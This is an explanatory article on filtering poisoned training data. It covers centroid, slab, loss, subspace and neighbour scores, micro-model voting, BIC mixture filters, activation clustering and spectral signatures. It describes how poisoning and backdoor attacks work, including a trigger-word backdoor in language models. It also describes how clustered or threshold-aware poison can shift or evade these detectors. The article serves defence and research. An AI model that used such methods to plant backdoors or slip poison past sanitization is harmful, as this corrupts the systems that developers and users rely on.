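# Filtering poisoned training data with anomaly detection and feature selection

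## What is poisoned training data, and what does a filter do about it?

Machine-learning models learn their behaviour from examples. A spam classifier, for instance, learns from emails that people have marked as spam or legitimate. In data poisoning, an attacker adds examples to the training set, or alters existing ones, so that the model learns something the attacker wants. The added or altered examples are called poisoned examples, and their share of the training set is the poisoning rate. Unlike tampering with the model directly, data poisoning requires no access to the model's parameters.

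*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers misled a program that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. Few attacks outside research have been documented, and those it lists all hit systems that kept learning after release. One was Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from its conversations on Twitter in 2016 and which Microsoft took down within a day. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to shift Gmail's spam classifier in their favour. Poisoning has since become easier because developers scrape training text from the open web, so anyone who can publish a page might get it into a training set.

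One defence is a filter, which scores every training example for suspicion, removes the most suspicious ones and passes the rest on to training. Much of the literature calls this data sanitization. Its difficulty depends a good deal on what the attacker wants the poison to do.

### What attackers want

Some attackers want the model to do worse on everything. In 2008, Nelson and colleagues demonstrated this kind of attack on a spam classifier, using spam messages that contained long runs of words from legitimate mail. A classifier trained on such messages learns to associate ordinary words with spam and starts blocking legitimate mail. Vassilev and colleagues call this availability poisoning, since a classifier with enough false alarms is no longer usable. It is the easiest kind of poisoning to notice because it lowers accuracy on a normal test set. A developer who watches the standard metrics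 will usually see the drop, but only after the training run is over.

In targeted poisoning, an attacker tries to make a model commit one chosen error. In one case from the NIST taxonomy, someone submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that collects and classifies suspicious files, so that it would misclassify that family. An error this narrow barely changes average accuracy.

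A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. In 2017, Gu and colleagues built BadNets, the first backdoor created by poisoning training data. They put a small patch on some of the training images and changed the labels of those images to a class of their choice. The classifier learned to assign any image with the patch to that class. The attacker has to plant the trigger in the training data and later present it to the finished model. Language models can acquire backdoors too. ExecutiveGov reports that researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic used 250 planted documents to make models produce gibberish after a trigger word.

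Poison also differs in whether its labels are wrong. The BadNets images had false labels, as do the examples in label flipping, where the attacker marks spam as legitimate or the reverse. A person who looked at such an example could see the mistake. Clean-label poison has correct labels, so checking labels does not expose it. This kind of poison is realistic wherever somebody other than the attacker does the labelling. For example, an attacker can submit a file to a malware database, but antivirus software assigns its label. Vassilev and colleagues note that clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples to work. The distinction applies to supervised learning, but not to the first stage of training a language model, in which the model predicts the next piece of raw text and there is no separate label to check.

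### The four steps of a filter

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, divide defences against poisoning into those that remove suspicious examples from the training set, those that limit the effect of poison during training, and those that look for damage in the finished model. A filter belongs to the first group. According to *SoK* (2025), a review of backdoor defences, a defender can sometimes cut the trigger out of a poisoned example and keep the rest, but removing the whole example is simpler.

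Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, describe the whole procedure in four steps. Here it is for a set of emails, with one of the simplest detectors they study:

1. Fit the detector. The defender computes a summary of what is usual in the training set. Here the summary is two averages: the mean word counts of all emails labelled spam, and the mean word counts of all emails labelled legitimate.
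2. Score each example. A function *s*(*x*, *y*) turns the features *x* of an email and its label *y* into a single number. Here the number is the distance between the email's word counts and the average for its label.
3. Remove the examples whose scores lie above a threshold.
4. Train the model on the examples that remain.

Anomaly detection relies on the assumption that an attacker has to make poison differ from clean data, because poison that looked just like clean data would do little to change the model. For example, a spam message padded with hundreds of words from ordinary letters would probably be far from the average spam message, so the detector would give it a high score. But even if the assumption holds, the poison may differ in a way the detector doesn't measure.

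The defender also has to choose the threshold. Koh and colleagues assume that the defender discards a fixed share of each class, for example the 5% with the highest scores. Such a filter removes 5% of the data even when none of it is poisoned. Other filters are designed to avoid this. *SCR* (2026) describes a detector of the same name that first screens whole classes for signs of poison. On three unpoisoned image datasets, it flagged no class and so removed nothing.

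The defender does not know which examples are clean, and therefore usually fits the detector on the whole suspect set. Koh and colleagues state that their detector's parameters come from the clean and poisoned data together. So the "average spam message" in the example above is partly an average of the attacker's messages. If 3% of the messages in a class are poisoned and all sit at one point, the average moves 3% of the way towards that point. This shift is small, but a few examples can move some detectors much further than others. A defender who has some trusted data, meaning examples they have good reason to believe no attacker has touched, can fit the detector on those instead.

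### Filtering with and without a trial model

People often describe filtering as removing poison before the data reaches a model, and this is literally true of the detector with the two averages. It needs only the emails and their labels, and the defender trains just one model, after the filtering is done.

Other detectors need a model to produce their scores. Koh and colleagues include one that uses the training loss, which measures how badly a model fits an example. The defender trains a trial model on the full suspect set, removes the examples with the highest loss, and then trains the final model on the rest. Nelson and colleagues proposed a method that goes further and checks whether adding each example to the training set lowers the model's accuracy. Detectors that use a neural network's representations, the vectors of internal activations it computes for its inputs, also need an already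 trained network. In all these cases, filtering data "before it reaches a model" can only mean filtering it before it reaches the model that people will use.

Filtering with a trial model may require two or more training runs. A trial model that learned from poisoned data may itself contain the backdoor, so nobody should deploy it. The suspicion scores also come from a model that the attacker has influenced. In return, the defender gets a richer description of each example than the raw data offers.

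### Measuring a filter's errors

A filter can miss poisoned examples and remove clean ones. The true positive rate is the share of poisoned examples it removes, and the false positive rate is the share of clean examples it removes. Precision is the share of removed examples that were poisoned. Calculating any of these requires knowing which examples are poisoned, so most published figures come from experiments in which researchers planted the poison themselves.

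*SCR*, a recent paper, reports that its detector found at least 98% of the poisoned examples in every setting tested, with a mean false positive rate below 2% on each of the three datasets. Its comparisons with other detectors show why one number is not enough to judge a detector. Against one attack, AGPD had a false positive rate of 33.43%, meaning it discarded a third of the clean data, while SCR discarded 0.30%. Another detector, CT, had the best average true positive rate among the older methods on one dataset but missed every poisoned example from one particular attack, which an attacker could choose to use.

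Whether rates like 98% and 2% come close to solving the problem depends on how rare the poisoned examples are. Suppose 500 of the 1,000,000 examples in a training set are poisoned, and a filter has a true positive rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%.

| | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 495 | 5 | 500 |
| Clean | 9,995 | 989,505 | 999,500 |
| All | 10,490 | 989,510 | 1,000,000 |

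The filter catches 495 poisoned examples and leaves 5. It also discards 9,995 clean ones. Precision is 495 out of 10,490, or about 4.7%, so more than 95% of what the filter removes is harmless. The cause is the base rate: there are about 2,000 clean examples for every poisoned one, and 1% of a very large number is still large. With π for the poisoning rate, TPR for the true positive rate and FPR for the false positive rate, the general formula is

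precision = (π × TPR) / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

If 100,000 of the million examples were poisoned, the same filter would have a precision of about 92%. With 500 poisoned examples, it would need a false positive rate of about 0.05%, or one clean example in 2,000, to reach 50% precision. A fixed rule that discards the top 5% has even lower precision, at most 1%, because it removes 50,000 examples and at most 500 of them are poisoned.

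How much low precision matters depends on how the defender uses the filter. If the defender just deletes the flagged examples, losing 1% of the clean data may be acceptable, provided that the lost examples are ordinary ones. If people have to inspect the flagged examples by hand, they will read about 21 for every poisoned one they find. The filter's output is also very weak evidence that an attack took place when 95% of the flagged examples are clean.

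These rates don't measure whether the attack still works. For a backdoor, the attack success rate does. It is the share of test inputs containing the trigger on which the trained model does what the attacker wanted. Accuracy on clean test data cannot replace it, because a model with a backdoor can behave normally whenever the trigger is absent. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) argues for reporting attack success explicitly for this reason. The attack success rate also may not closely follow the true positive rate. The 5 poisoned examples left in the table might be too few to plant a backdoor, in which case the filter has succeeded, or they might be enough. Finding out requires training a model on the filtered data and testing it.

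### What official guidance asks for

The most practical official document is *AI Data Security* (2025), an information sheet by the US National Security Agency (NSA), Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), with partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies tell organisations to run anomaly detection on training data and remove suspicious points before training, then to sanitize the data again before each later process that adjusts the model's parameters, including fine-tuning.

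Much of the agencies' advice, though, is about where data comes from. They advise organisations to record the origin of their data, digitally sign each revision and check cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints that change when a file changes. The agencies are concerned about large image datasets that are lists of web links, because anyone who buys an expired domain on the list controls what the link delivers. They estimate that enough control for effective poisoning would cost roughly $1,000 in many cases, and as little as $60 for one dataset. A hash check at download exposes a swapped file without any guess about what poison looks like, but it doesn't help if the file was already bad when the curator first recorded it. Pages from a general web crawl have no original version to compare with, and the agencies advise organisations that lack the resources to vet such data to avoid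 it for now.

The agencies call filtering at that scale "a best-effort endeavor", consider it impractical to prescribe precise methods, and would like the companies that build large models to provide test results showing that their filters work. Their advice for telling an attack from the ordinary drift of data over time looks weak against backdoors. They suggest watching the system's performance and treating abrupt changes as the more likely sign of an attacker. This suits attacks on overall accuracy, but a backdoor may cause no visible change until somebody uses the trigger.

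NIST's guidance is voluntary and creates no legal standard. Vassilev and colleagues list data sanitization as a mitigation for all three kinds of poisoning, usually alongside access controls or changes to the training method. They think it works better when the attacker controls a relatively large part of the data than against stealthy attacks, and they warn that finding poison in a large training corpus "may be very difficult". They don't recommend an acceptable level of risk, because that depends on the application, so each developer must decide how many missed examples and how much lost data to tolerate.

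## How do statistical detectors decide that an example is an outlier?

"Outlier" has no single mathematical definition, so a filter's designer has to choose one. Koh and colleagues define five suspicion scores, picked to cover a broad range of approaches. The filter's four steps stay the same, and only the formula for the score *s*(*x*, *y*) changes. In the formulas below, *x* is the list of an example's feature values and *y* is its label. The centroid μ(*y*) is the average of *x* over all examples with the label *y*, and ‖ ‖ means the length of the vector between the bars.

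### Distance to the centroid and the slab score

The email filter described earlier used the distance from an example to the centroid of its class:

*s*(*x*, *y*) = ‖*x* − μ(*y*)‖

The intuition is that examples of a class gather around their average, or centroid, so one far from it probably doesn't belong. This works well if each class forms a single, roughly round cloud. But suppose legitimate mail consists of business letters and football newsletters. The centroid then lies between the two groups, and an ordinary newsletter may get a higher outlier score than a strange email that falls between them. The formula also gives every feature the same weight, however little it helps to tell the classes apart.

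Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, proposed the slab score, which measures distance in one direction only:

*s*(*x*, *y*) = |(μ(1) − μ(2)) · (*x* − μ(*y*))|

Here μ(1) and μ(2) are the centroids of the two classes. The dot product is the example's distance from its own centroid along the line that joins the centroids, multiplied by the distance between them. This multiplier is the same for every example, so it doesn't affect the ranking, and dividing by it gives a score in units of distance. Using this score assumes that only this line matters for separating the classes, which amounts to a choice of features. It also assumes that harmful poison stands out along the line. The centroids need to be well apart, since otherwise the direction of the line is mostly noise.

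Suppose the centroids are at (0, 0) and (10, 0), and an example at (3, 8) is labeled as the class centered at (0, 0). Its distance to its centroid is √(3² + 8²), or about 8.5. Its slab score is |(−10, 0) · (3, 8)| = 30, which is 3 after dividing by 10, the distance between the centroids. If both thresholds are 6, the centroid distance flags this example but the slab score does not.

An example at (8, 0) with the same label has a centroid distance of 8, slightly less than the previous example's, but its slab score is also 8. It lies near the middle of the other class and may well have the wrong label. The two examples look about equally suspicious by centroid distance, although they are unusual in quite different ways.

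### Loss, subspace and neighbours

The loss score is the training loss ℓ of an example under a trial model:

*s*(*x*, *y*) = ℓ(θ; *x*, *y*)

Here θ stands for the trial model's parameters. Koh and colleagues mostly use a support vector machine (SVM), which in their experiments separates two classes with a flat boundary. Its loss is zero for an example well on the correct side of the boundary and grows as the example moves towards the boundary and past it. For a linear model like this, the loss score resembles the slab score, except that training determines the direction. The score misses poisoned examples if the trial model has learned to fit them well, because their loss is then low. This can happen when the attack has worked.

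The subspace score is for data that vary in far fewer ways than they have features. In emails, for instance, "interest" and "mortgage" tend to occur together, so one direction can describe much of the variation in both counts. A calculation called singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the *k* directions that account for as much of the data as possible. The score is the length of the part of *x* that those directions leave out:

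*s*(*x*, *y*) = ‖*x* − *VV*ᵀ*x*‖

The columns of the matrix *V* are the *k* main directions. Koh and colleagues choose the smallest *k* that leaves an error of 5%. They assume that clean data lie close to the subspace spanned by these directions and that poisoned examples have a large component outside it. A group of similar poisoned examples can break this assumption by pulling one of the main directions towards itself.

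The last of the five is the distance from an example to its *k*-th nearest neighbour in the suspect set:

*s*(*x*, *y*) = ‖*x* − *n*(*x*, *k*)‖

Here *n*(*x*, *k*) is the *k*-th nearest neighbour of *x*, and Koh and colleagues set *k* to 5. This method can work even if clean data don't form a round cloud. A football newsletter gets a low score because other football newsletters are nearby, however far it is from the centroid. The method relies on the assumption that poisoned examples are isolated, which fails when they are one another's neighbours.

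The two earlier examples show how much the scores differ. Suppose the main subspace is the horizontal axis, and the trial model's boundary is halfway between the centroids, with the model outputting 1 at (0, 0) and −1 at (10, 0).

| Score | Example at (3, 8) | Example at (8, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to centroid | 8.5 | 8 |
| Slab, divided by 10 | 3 | 8 |
| Loss | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Length outside the subspace | 8 | 0 |

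The subspace score flags only the example at (3, 8), while the slab and loss scores rank (8, 0) as more suspicious. The neighbour distance depends on where the other examples are but ignores their labels, so it would probably not flag (8, 0), which has many neighbours from the other class. A defender can use several scores together, as Steinhardt and colleagues do with the centroid distance and the slab score, but each additional test may remove more clean data.

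Detectors usually flag examples that are far from their neighbours, but this rule can be backwards for a particular attack. Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025), in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, study an attack whose poisoned examples sit closer together than clean ones, near the centroid of the class opposite their label. Their detector therefore flags an example if its average distance to its neighbours (by default, the nearest 10% of the dataset) is *below* a threshold. It made no errors on two image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. However, they designed it after looking at the poison from this one attack, and it would presumably also flag any dense group of ordinary examples.

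### How far poison can move the detector

When the defender fits them on the suspect data, all five scores also rely on the poison not having shifted the detector's estimate of normal data too much. Steinhardt and colleagues tested how much this matters for a filter that combines the centroid distance with the slab score. The task was to tell handwritten ones from sevens, and the attacker could add poisoned examples equal to 30% of the clean data. They showed that no attack could push the test error above about 7% if the filter used the true centroids. When the centroids were calculated from the poisoned data, they found an attack that raised it to 40%. At poisoning rates of 5% or less, they could still guarantee that the filter remained effective on this dataset.

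In practice, a defender does not know the true centroids but can approximate them from trusted data, as *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) assumes.

Koh and colleagues classify the loss, subspace and neighbour scores as sensitive because a small cluster of poisoned examples can shift these scores enough to look normal. The centroid distance and the slab score are more stable because they rely on class averages, but poison designed to stay within their thresholds can still pass. Koh and colleagues don't claim that this division is rigorous.

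More recent evidence partly supports this view. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) compared 11 anomaly detectors on sensor records from a water-treatment testbed. To training data meant to show only normal operation, they added records of attacks on the plant, equal to between 1% and 10% of the normal records. They then tested how well each detector recognised attacks in a separate, clean test set. Performance fell most for detectors based on distances or local density, which fits the view that neighbour scores are sensitive to contaminated training data. But the detector based on principal components, which is closely related to the subspace score, stayed relatively stable.

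The difference may be because Ozbek and colleagues chose the attack records at random, or by their closeness to the average normal record, without optimising them against any detector. They also found that a detector's performance after clean training poorly predicted its robustness, so a defender who picks the best performer on clean data may pick a fragile one.

### Many small detectors that vote

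A different way to protect the detector is to fit many of them, each on a small part of the data. Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, in *Data Sanitization* (2007), developed this idea for detectors that watch network traffic. Such a detector learns what normal packets look like, a packet being a small unit of transmitted data. Real traffic contains attacks, however, and a detector that trains on an attack may treat it as normal from then on. The proposed filter cleans the training traffic as follows:

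1. Divide a long recording into slices of equal duration, for example three hours.
2. Fit a separate detector, called a micro-model, on each slice.
3. Run every packet in the training set past every micro-model. Each micro-model gives the packet a 0 for normal or a 1 for abnormal.
4. Average these votes to get the packet's score. The average can count all micro-models equally or give more weight to those that trained on more packets.
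5. Keep the packets whose score is at most a threshold *V*, and fit the final detector on them.

The filter depends on each attack being confined to a few slices. Suppose there are 100 micro-models with equal votes, *V* is 0.45, and an attack occurs in 10 slices. The 10 micro-models trained on those slices may label the attack normal, but the other 90 should label it abnormal, so its score is 0.90 and the filter removes it. If the attack occurs in 60 slices, its score is only 0.40 and it stays in the data. In general, the filter removes an attack only if the share of micro-models that have learned it is less than 1 − *V*.

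Very short slices contain too little traffic to learn from, while long ones leave fewer micro-models to vote. Cretu and colleagues tried several slice lengths and found that three hours worked best.

The 2007 test used the first 300 of 500 hours of real traffic to build the micro-models, the next 100 to build the final detector, and the last 100 to test it. The test set had about 775,000 packets, 99 of which belonged to attacks. A year later, *Casting out Demons* (Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues) reported results for three hosts. The table gives the share of attack packets that the final detector caught and, in brackets, the share of harmless packets that set off false alarms. Anagram and Payl are two existing detectors that look at the bytes inside packets.

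| Detector and training data | Host www1 | Host www | Host lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anagram, unfiltered | 0% (0.07%) | 0% (0.01%) | 0% (0.04%) |
| Anagram, filtered | 100% (0.10%) | 100% (0.34%) | 100% (0.10%) |
| Payl, unfiltered | 0% (0.84%) | 40% (6.02%) | 64.19% (64.14%) |
| Payl, filtered | 76.76% (6.64%) | 61% (10.43%) | 86.54% (2.40%) |

These rates describe the finished detector's performance on new traffic, so they don't measure how many poisoned or clean packets the filter removed. Anagram's jump from 0% to 100% is still strong evidence that attacks in its training data had prevented detection. Payl improved less, partly because some of the attacks resembled normal traffic in the features it measures.

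However, the attacks in the traffic all came from one family, and Cretu and colleagues chose *V* from the range that gave the best detection. A defender who doesn't know where the attacks are can't tune the threshold this way. Attacks are also rare compared with normal traffic, so false alarms can outnumber correct ones. On www1, filtered Anagram produced 776 false alarms and 99 correct ones. The researchers proposed sending suspicious packets to a slower, closely monitored copy of the server, which would check whether the packets were harmful.

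Cretu and colleagues also tested a case that violated the main assumption, by putting the same attack into every slice and into the data for the final detector. Anagram's detection rate fell from 100% to between 29% and 38%, depending on the host. As a remedy, they proposed that several sites share models of the traffic each had rejected. A site could then discard packets that its own micro-models had accepted if they matched traffic another site had rejected. This restored detection to 100% in tests where only one of the three hosts had poisoned data.

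The version of this remedy that rechecked the training packets didn't raise false alarms, but it took 11 to 33 minutes. A faster version, which subtracted one model from another, took under half a minute but more than doubled the false alarm rate on two of the hosts. Sharing helps only if the attack hasn't poisoned all the sites and the other sites are honest.

### Asking whether an example fits another class better

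Centroid distance treats each class as a single cluster, which is often wrong. A mixture model describes a class as several clusters, called components, each with its own probability distribution. Legitimate mail might have one component for business letters and another for newsletters. If somebody adds business letters labeled "spam" to the training data, the spam class will probably gain a component that looks like business letters.

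Li, Miller and colleagues, in *BIC-based Mixture Model Defense against Data Poisoning Attacks on Classifiers*, built a filter on this observation. They had tested an earlier version on the same five datasets in *A BIC-based Mixture Model Defense against Data Poisoning Attacks on Classifiers* (2021). The filter has to decide how many components there should be and which of them are poisoned. It does both with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a measure that weighs a model's fit against its complexity:

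BIC = (number of parameters) × ½ log(number of examples) − (log-likelihood of the data)

The log-likelihood is higher when the model makes the observed data more probable, so a low BIC means a good fit with few parameters. With 20,000 examples, the penalty for each parameter is equivalent to about 5 units of log-likelihood, so a component with 100 parameters is worth keeping only if it raises the log-likelihood by about 500.

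The filter first fits a mixture model to each class, using the number of components that gives the lowest BIC. It can then leave each component alone, move out only the examples that fit another class better, or delete the component and move each of its examples to whichever remaining component fits it best, in any class.

At each step, the filter makes the single change that lowers the total BIC most, and it stops when no change lowers it further. For example, moving the business letters labelled as spam to the legitimate class lowers the BIC by improving the fit. If their old component then disappears, the BIC falls further because the model is simpler. Once it stops, the filter removes every training example whose final class differs from its label. The procedure isn't guaranteed to find the best arrangement, and it can't restore a deleted component.

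Li and colleagues tested the filter mainly on mislabelled examples that reduce overall accuracy, and excluded backdoors. They compared it with a filter that checks each example's label against those of its 10 nearest neighbours, which differs from the neighbour-distance rule above. For each dataset, the table shows the strongest attack from their main series of tests, except for the spam row, which shows the largest attack on a single class. The classifier is an SVM for the first three datasets and a neural network for the other two. The last column gives the true and false positive rates of the mixture filter.

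| Dataset | Accuracy with no attack | Poisoned, no filter | Mixture filter | Neighbour filter | TPR / FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 95.2% | 75.0% | 93.3% | 77.5% | 88.7% / 6.5% |
| 20 Newsgroups (texts) | 91.7% | 52.8% | 87.4% | 73.9% | 77.6% / 1.6% |
| MNIST (digits) | 96.2% | 57.1% | 94.4% | 95.4% | 93.2% / 5.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (photos) | 86.3% | 74.3% | 84.2% | 67.5% | 92.9% / 16.3% |
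| STL-10 (photos) | 90.3% | 81.7% | 89.0% | 70.7% | 80.4% / 0.3% |

The mixture filter recovered most of the lost accuracy on all five datasets. The spam test used a very large attack, which added 6,000 legitimate emails labeled "spam" to a training set of about 17,500. But the filter was far from perfect at finding individual poisoned examples, and on CIFAR-10 it discarded about a sixth of the clean data.

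The detector also removes some examples when there is no poison. Li and colleagues report that it removed 789 emails from the clean spam set, about 4.5% of the total, but they also give a false positive rate of only 1.8%. The SVM's accuracy rose slightly after the removal. Most of the removed emails probably fitted both classes about equally well, so the classifier had little to learn from them.

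The filter did less well in other tests. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of object, an attack on every class cut accuracy from 56.1% to 46.9%, and the filter raised it only to 48.6%. Against a targeted clean-label attack on CIFAR-10, the filter reduced the attack's success rate from 93% to about 46%, which would still be useful to an attacker. The filter found 68% of the poisoned examples when the mislabelled texts came from near the boundary between classes, compared with 87% when the texts were chosen at random.

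The calculation took about 13 minutes on 20 Newsgroups, compared with three seconds for the neighbour filter. On CIFAR-10 it took five minutes, less than the 14 minutes needed to train the network.

### What each method needs to know

The five scores only rank the examples, so the defender still has to choose a threshold for removing them. This is hard because the defender usually doesn't know the poisoning rate. Koh and colleagues removed 5% of each class in a test where the attacker added at most 3%, but a defender facing a 20% attack would have to remove much more. Li and colleagues gave one competing filter the true poisoning rate so that it could perform at its best, but a real defender usually wouldn't have that information.

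| Method | How much to remove | Structure of the data | Does it use labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centroid distance | Defender sets a threshold | One cloud per class | Yes |
| Slab score | Defender sets a threshold | One cloud per class | Yes |
| Loss | Defender sets a threshold | Depends on the trial model | Yes |
| Subspace | Defender sets a threshold | Number of main directions | No |
| Neighbour distance | Defender sets a threshold | Number of neighbours | No |
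| Micro-models | Defender sets a voting threshold | Length of the slices | No |
| Mixture filter | BIC decides | BIC chooses the number of clouds | Yes |

A defender using micro-models has to estimate how many slices of the data an attack could reach, rather than how many examples are poisoned. This may be easier when the defender knows how the data arrived. A burst of attack traffic that lasts two hours affects one or two slices, however many packets it contains.

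The mixture filter doesn't need the poisoning rate, the number of clusters or trusted data, which gives it an advantage over its competitors. In the MNIST test, the neighbour filter with 10 neighbours was slightly better than the mixture filter, but with 3 its accuracy fell from 95.4% to 84.6%. Previous researchers had used clean data to choose 10. An older mixture filter by the same team required the clean class to be identified. Without that information, it found only 11% of the poison in the 6,000-email attack and threw out 39% of the clean emails.

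In exchange, the defender has to assume a form for each component. Li and colleagues use one kind of distribution for word counts and another for images, and they acknowledge that real data may not follow either. Their filter also depends heavily on labels. An example that fits its own class better than any other stays in the training set, even if that fit is poor.

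## How do detectors use the internal representations of a trained model?

Most of the detectors described so far measure features that come straight from the data, such as word counts. These features are poor at revealing a backdoor whose trigger is a small mark on an image. A one-pixel trigger in a 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 photo leaves 1,023 of the 1,024 pixels unchanged. If the photo shows a plane and is labelled "bird", a person would spot the mistake, but a detector that compares pixel values probably wouldn't, because ordinary photos of birds vary so much.

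A trained network's internal representations give a detector better features than raw pixels do. The network passes each image through a series of layers, and training adjusts these layers until the later representations make the classes easy to tell apart. Suppose an attacker has added 250 planes with a grey pixel to the bird class. Only the pixel distinguishes these images from ordinary planes, so the easiest way for the network to fit their labels is to treat the pixel as strong evidence for "bird". Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) argue in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* that training therefore amplifies the trigger, which moves the poisoned images away from the ordinary birds. When they ran their detector on raw pixels, the signal was too weak to find the poison.

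Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, suggest a second reason. The poisoned planes still look like planes, and the network has to tell ordinary planes from birds, so its representations should keep some of that difference. It doesn't need to separate one kind of bird from another, since they share a label, so the representations should contain less of the harmless variation that hides poison in raw data.

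Both arguments hold only if the network has learned the trigger, so the defender trains a trial model on the full suspect set. Neither rules out attacks designed to remove the separation. The survey *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) lists activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE among the detectors that look for anomalies in representations.

### Activation clustering

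Chen and colleagues' method looks for two groups within each class:

1. Train a network on the suspect set.
2. Run every training example through the network and record the activations of the last hidden layer, just before the output.
3. Sort these representations by label and reduce each one to 10 numbers. Chen and colleagues did this with independent component analysis, which looks for directions that vary independently of one another. Without this step, distances would mean little, because points with thousands of coordinates all tend to look about equally far apart.
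4. Split each class into two clusters with the *k*-means algorithm. It starts with two centres, assigns each example to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its examples, and repeats until the clusters settle.
5. Decide whether either cluster is poison.

The last step is necessary because a two-way split always returns two clusters, even in a clean class. The simplest test uses cluster size. If the defender believes an attacker could have poisoned at most 20% of a class, they flag the smaller cluster only if it holds less than 20% of the examples.

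Chen and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits from MNIST, road signs and film reviews. Clean classes usually split fairly evenly, at worst 30/70. Most classes with 15% poison split 15/85, so the size rule would work well for them. However, a road-sign class with 30% poison split 29/71, so no size limit could reliably separate it from the most uneven clean classes.

A test that needs more computation did better. The defender retrains the network without the suspicious cluster and uses it to classify the removed examples. The network should classify most of a cluster labeled "bird" as birds if they are ordinary birds, but as planes if they are planes with a trigger. Chen and colleagues divided the number of removed examples that received their own label by the number that received the most common other label, and treated a ratio below 1 as a sign of poison. Across ten classes, the ratio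 was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.5 for clean ones. They also tried the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. It needs no retraining but was less reliable, since one road-sign class scored 0.09 both with and without poison.

When 10% of each MNIST class was poisoned, clustering the model's internal representations correctly classified 99.97% of the examples as poisoned or clean. Clustering the raw pixels in the same way classified 58.6% correctly, or 90.8% when a third of each class was poisoned. On the road signs and film reviews, clustering the internal representations separated the poisoned examples from the clean ones without error.

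Chen and colleagues then merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into a single class to see whether the split would follow the digits instead of the poison. Accuracy stayed at about 99.9%. This supports their explanation, since training had never required the network to distinguish those three digits.

A defender can also inspect the clusters. In the film reviews, an automatic summary of the small cluster in the "negative" class showed the attacker's trigger word next to "good" and "fun", which are unusual words for negative reviews. After finding the poisoned examples, the defender can correct their labels instead of deleting them. On MNIST, Chen and colleagues removed the backdoor this way with 14 further passes over the corrected examples, whereas training from scratch took 80 passes over the full data.

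However, these triggers were fairly conspicuous. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, a 2021 review, warns that a subtler trigger, such as a single altered pixel in CIFAR-10 images, can leave poisoned and clean representations poorly separated.

### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues' spectral method scores examples along one direction instead of splitting them into groups. A group of similar poisoned examples can defeat the subspace score described earlier by pulling a main direction towards itself. The spectral method uses this pull by looking for poison along the main direction.

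Let *r*ᵢ be the representation of example *i* in a class with *n* examples. For each class, the detector works as follows:

1. Compute the average representation, *r̄* = (1/*n*) Σ *r*ᵢ.
2. Subtract it from every representation, and stack the results as the rows of a matrix *M*.
3. Find the top right singular vector *v* of *M*. This is the direction, as a vector of length 1, along which the centred representations vary most.
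4. Give each example the score

   τᵢ = ((*r*ᵢ − *r̄*) · *v*)².

5. Remove the examples with the highest scores. The number to remove is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned examples the defender expects.

The defender then retrains the network from scratch on what remains.

Suppose a class has 95 clean points centred at (0, 0) and 5 poisoned points centred at (6, 0), and both groups have a variance of 1 along each axis. The average of all 100 points is (0.3, 0). Along the second axis the variance is still 1, but along the first axis the distance between the groups adds to it:

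1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 6² ≈ 2.7.

The detector therefore chooses the first axis. On average, a poisoned point scores (6 − 0.3)² + 1, or about 33, while a clean point scores 0.3² + 1, or about 1. Removing the points with the highest scores will remove most of the poison.

Tran and colleagues proved a general version of this. Let ε be the poisoned share of the class, and suppose that neither the clean nor the poisoned group has a variance above σ² in any direction. If the squared distance between the two centres is at least 6σ²/ε, some threshold on the score misses less than a share ε of the poison and removes less than a share ε of the clean data. The example would need a squared distance of 120 but has only 36. The detector works anyway because the proof has to cover data of any shape, including data that is much harder to separate. Rare poison is harder to find because the required squared distance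 grows as ε shrinks, from 120 in the example to 600 at 1% poison.

In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 mislabelled images, each with a small coloured mark, to a class of 5,000. The table shows some of their results. The last column shows how often a network trained only on clean data makes the same error.

| Target class | Poisoned images added | Attack success, no filter | Poisoned images left | Attack success, filtered | Clean network |
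|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Bird | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Cat | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Frog | 250 | 88.8% | 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Horse | 250 | 99.8% | 0 | 1.0% | 0.8% |

The filter removed the backdoor in every row, including the first, where it missed almost a quarter of the poisoned images. The 57 that remained were apparently too few for the network to learn the trigger. That attack was also the weakest before filtering, which fits the idea that poison is easier to detect when the network has learned the trigger well.

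The procedure discards many clean images. With an expected 250 poisoned images, it removes 375 from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in total, and at least 3,500 of them are clean. Removing them didn't noticeably reduce the network's accuracy on ordinary test images, which stayed between 92% and 93%.

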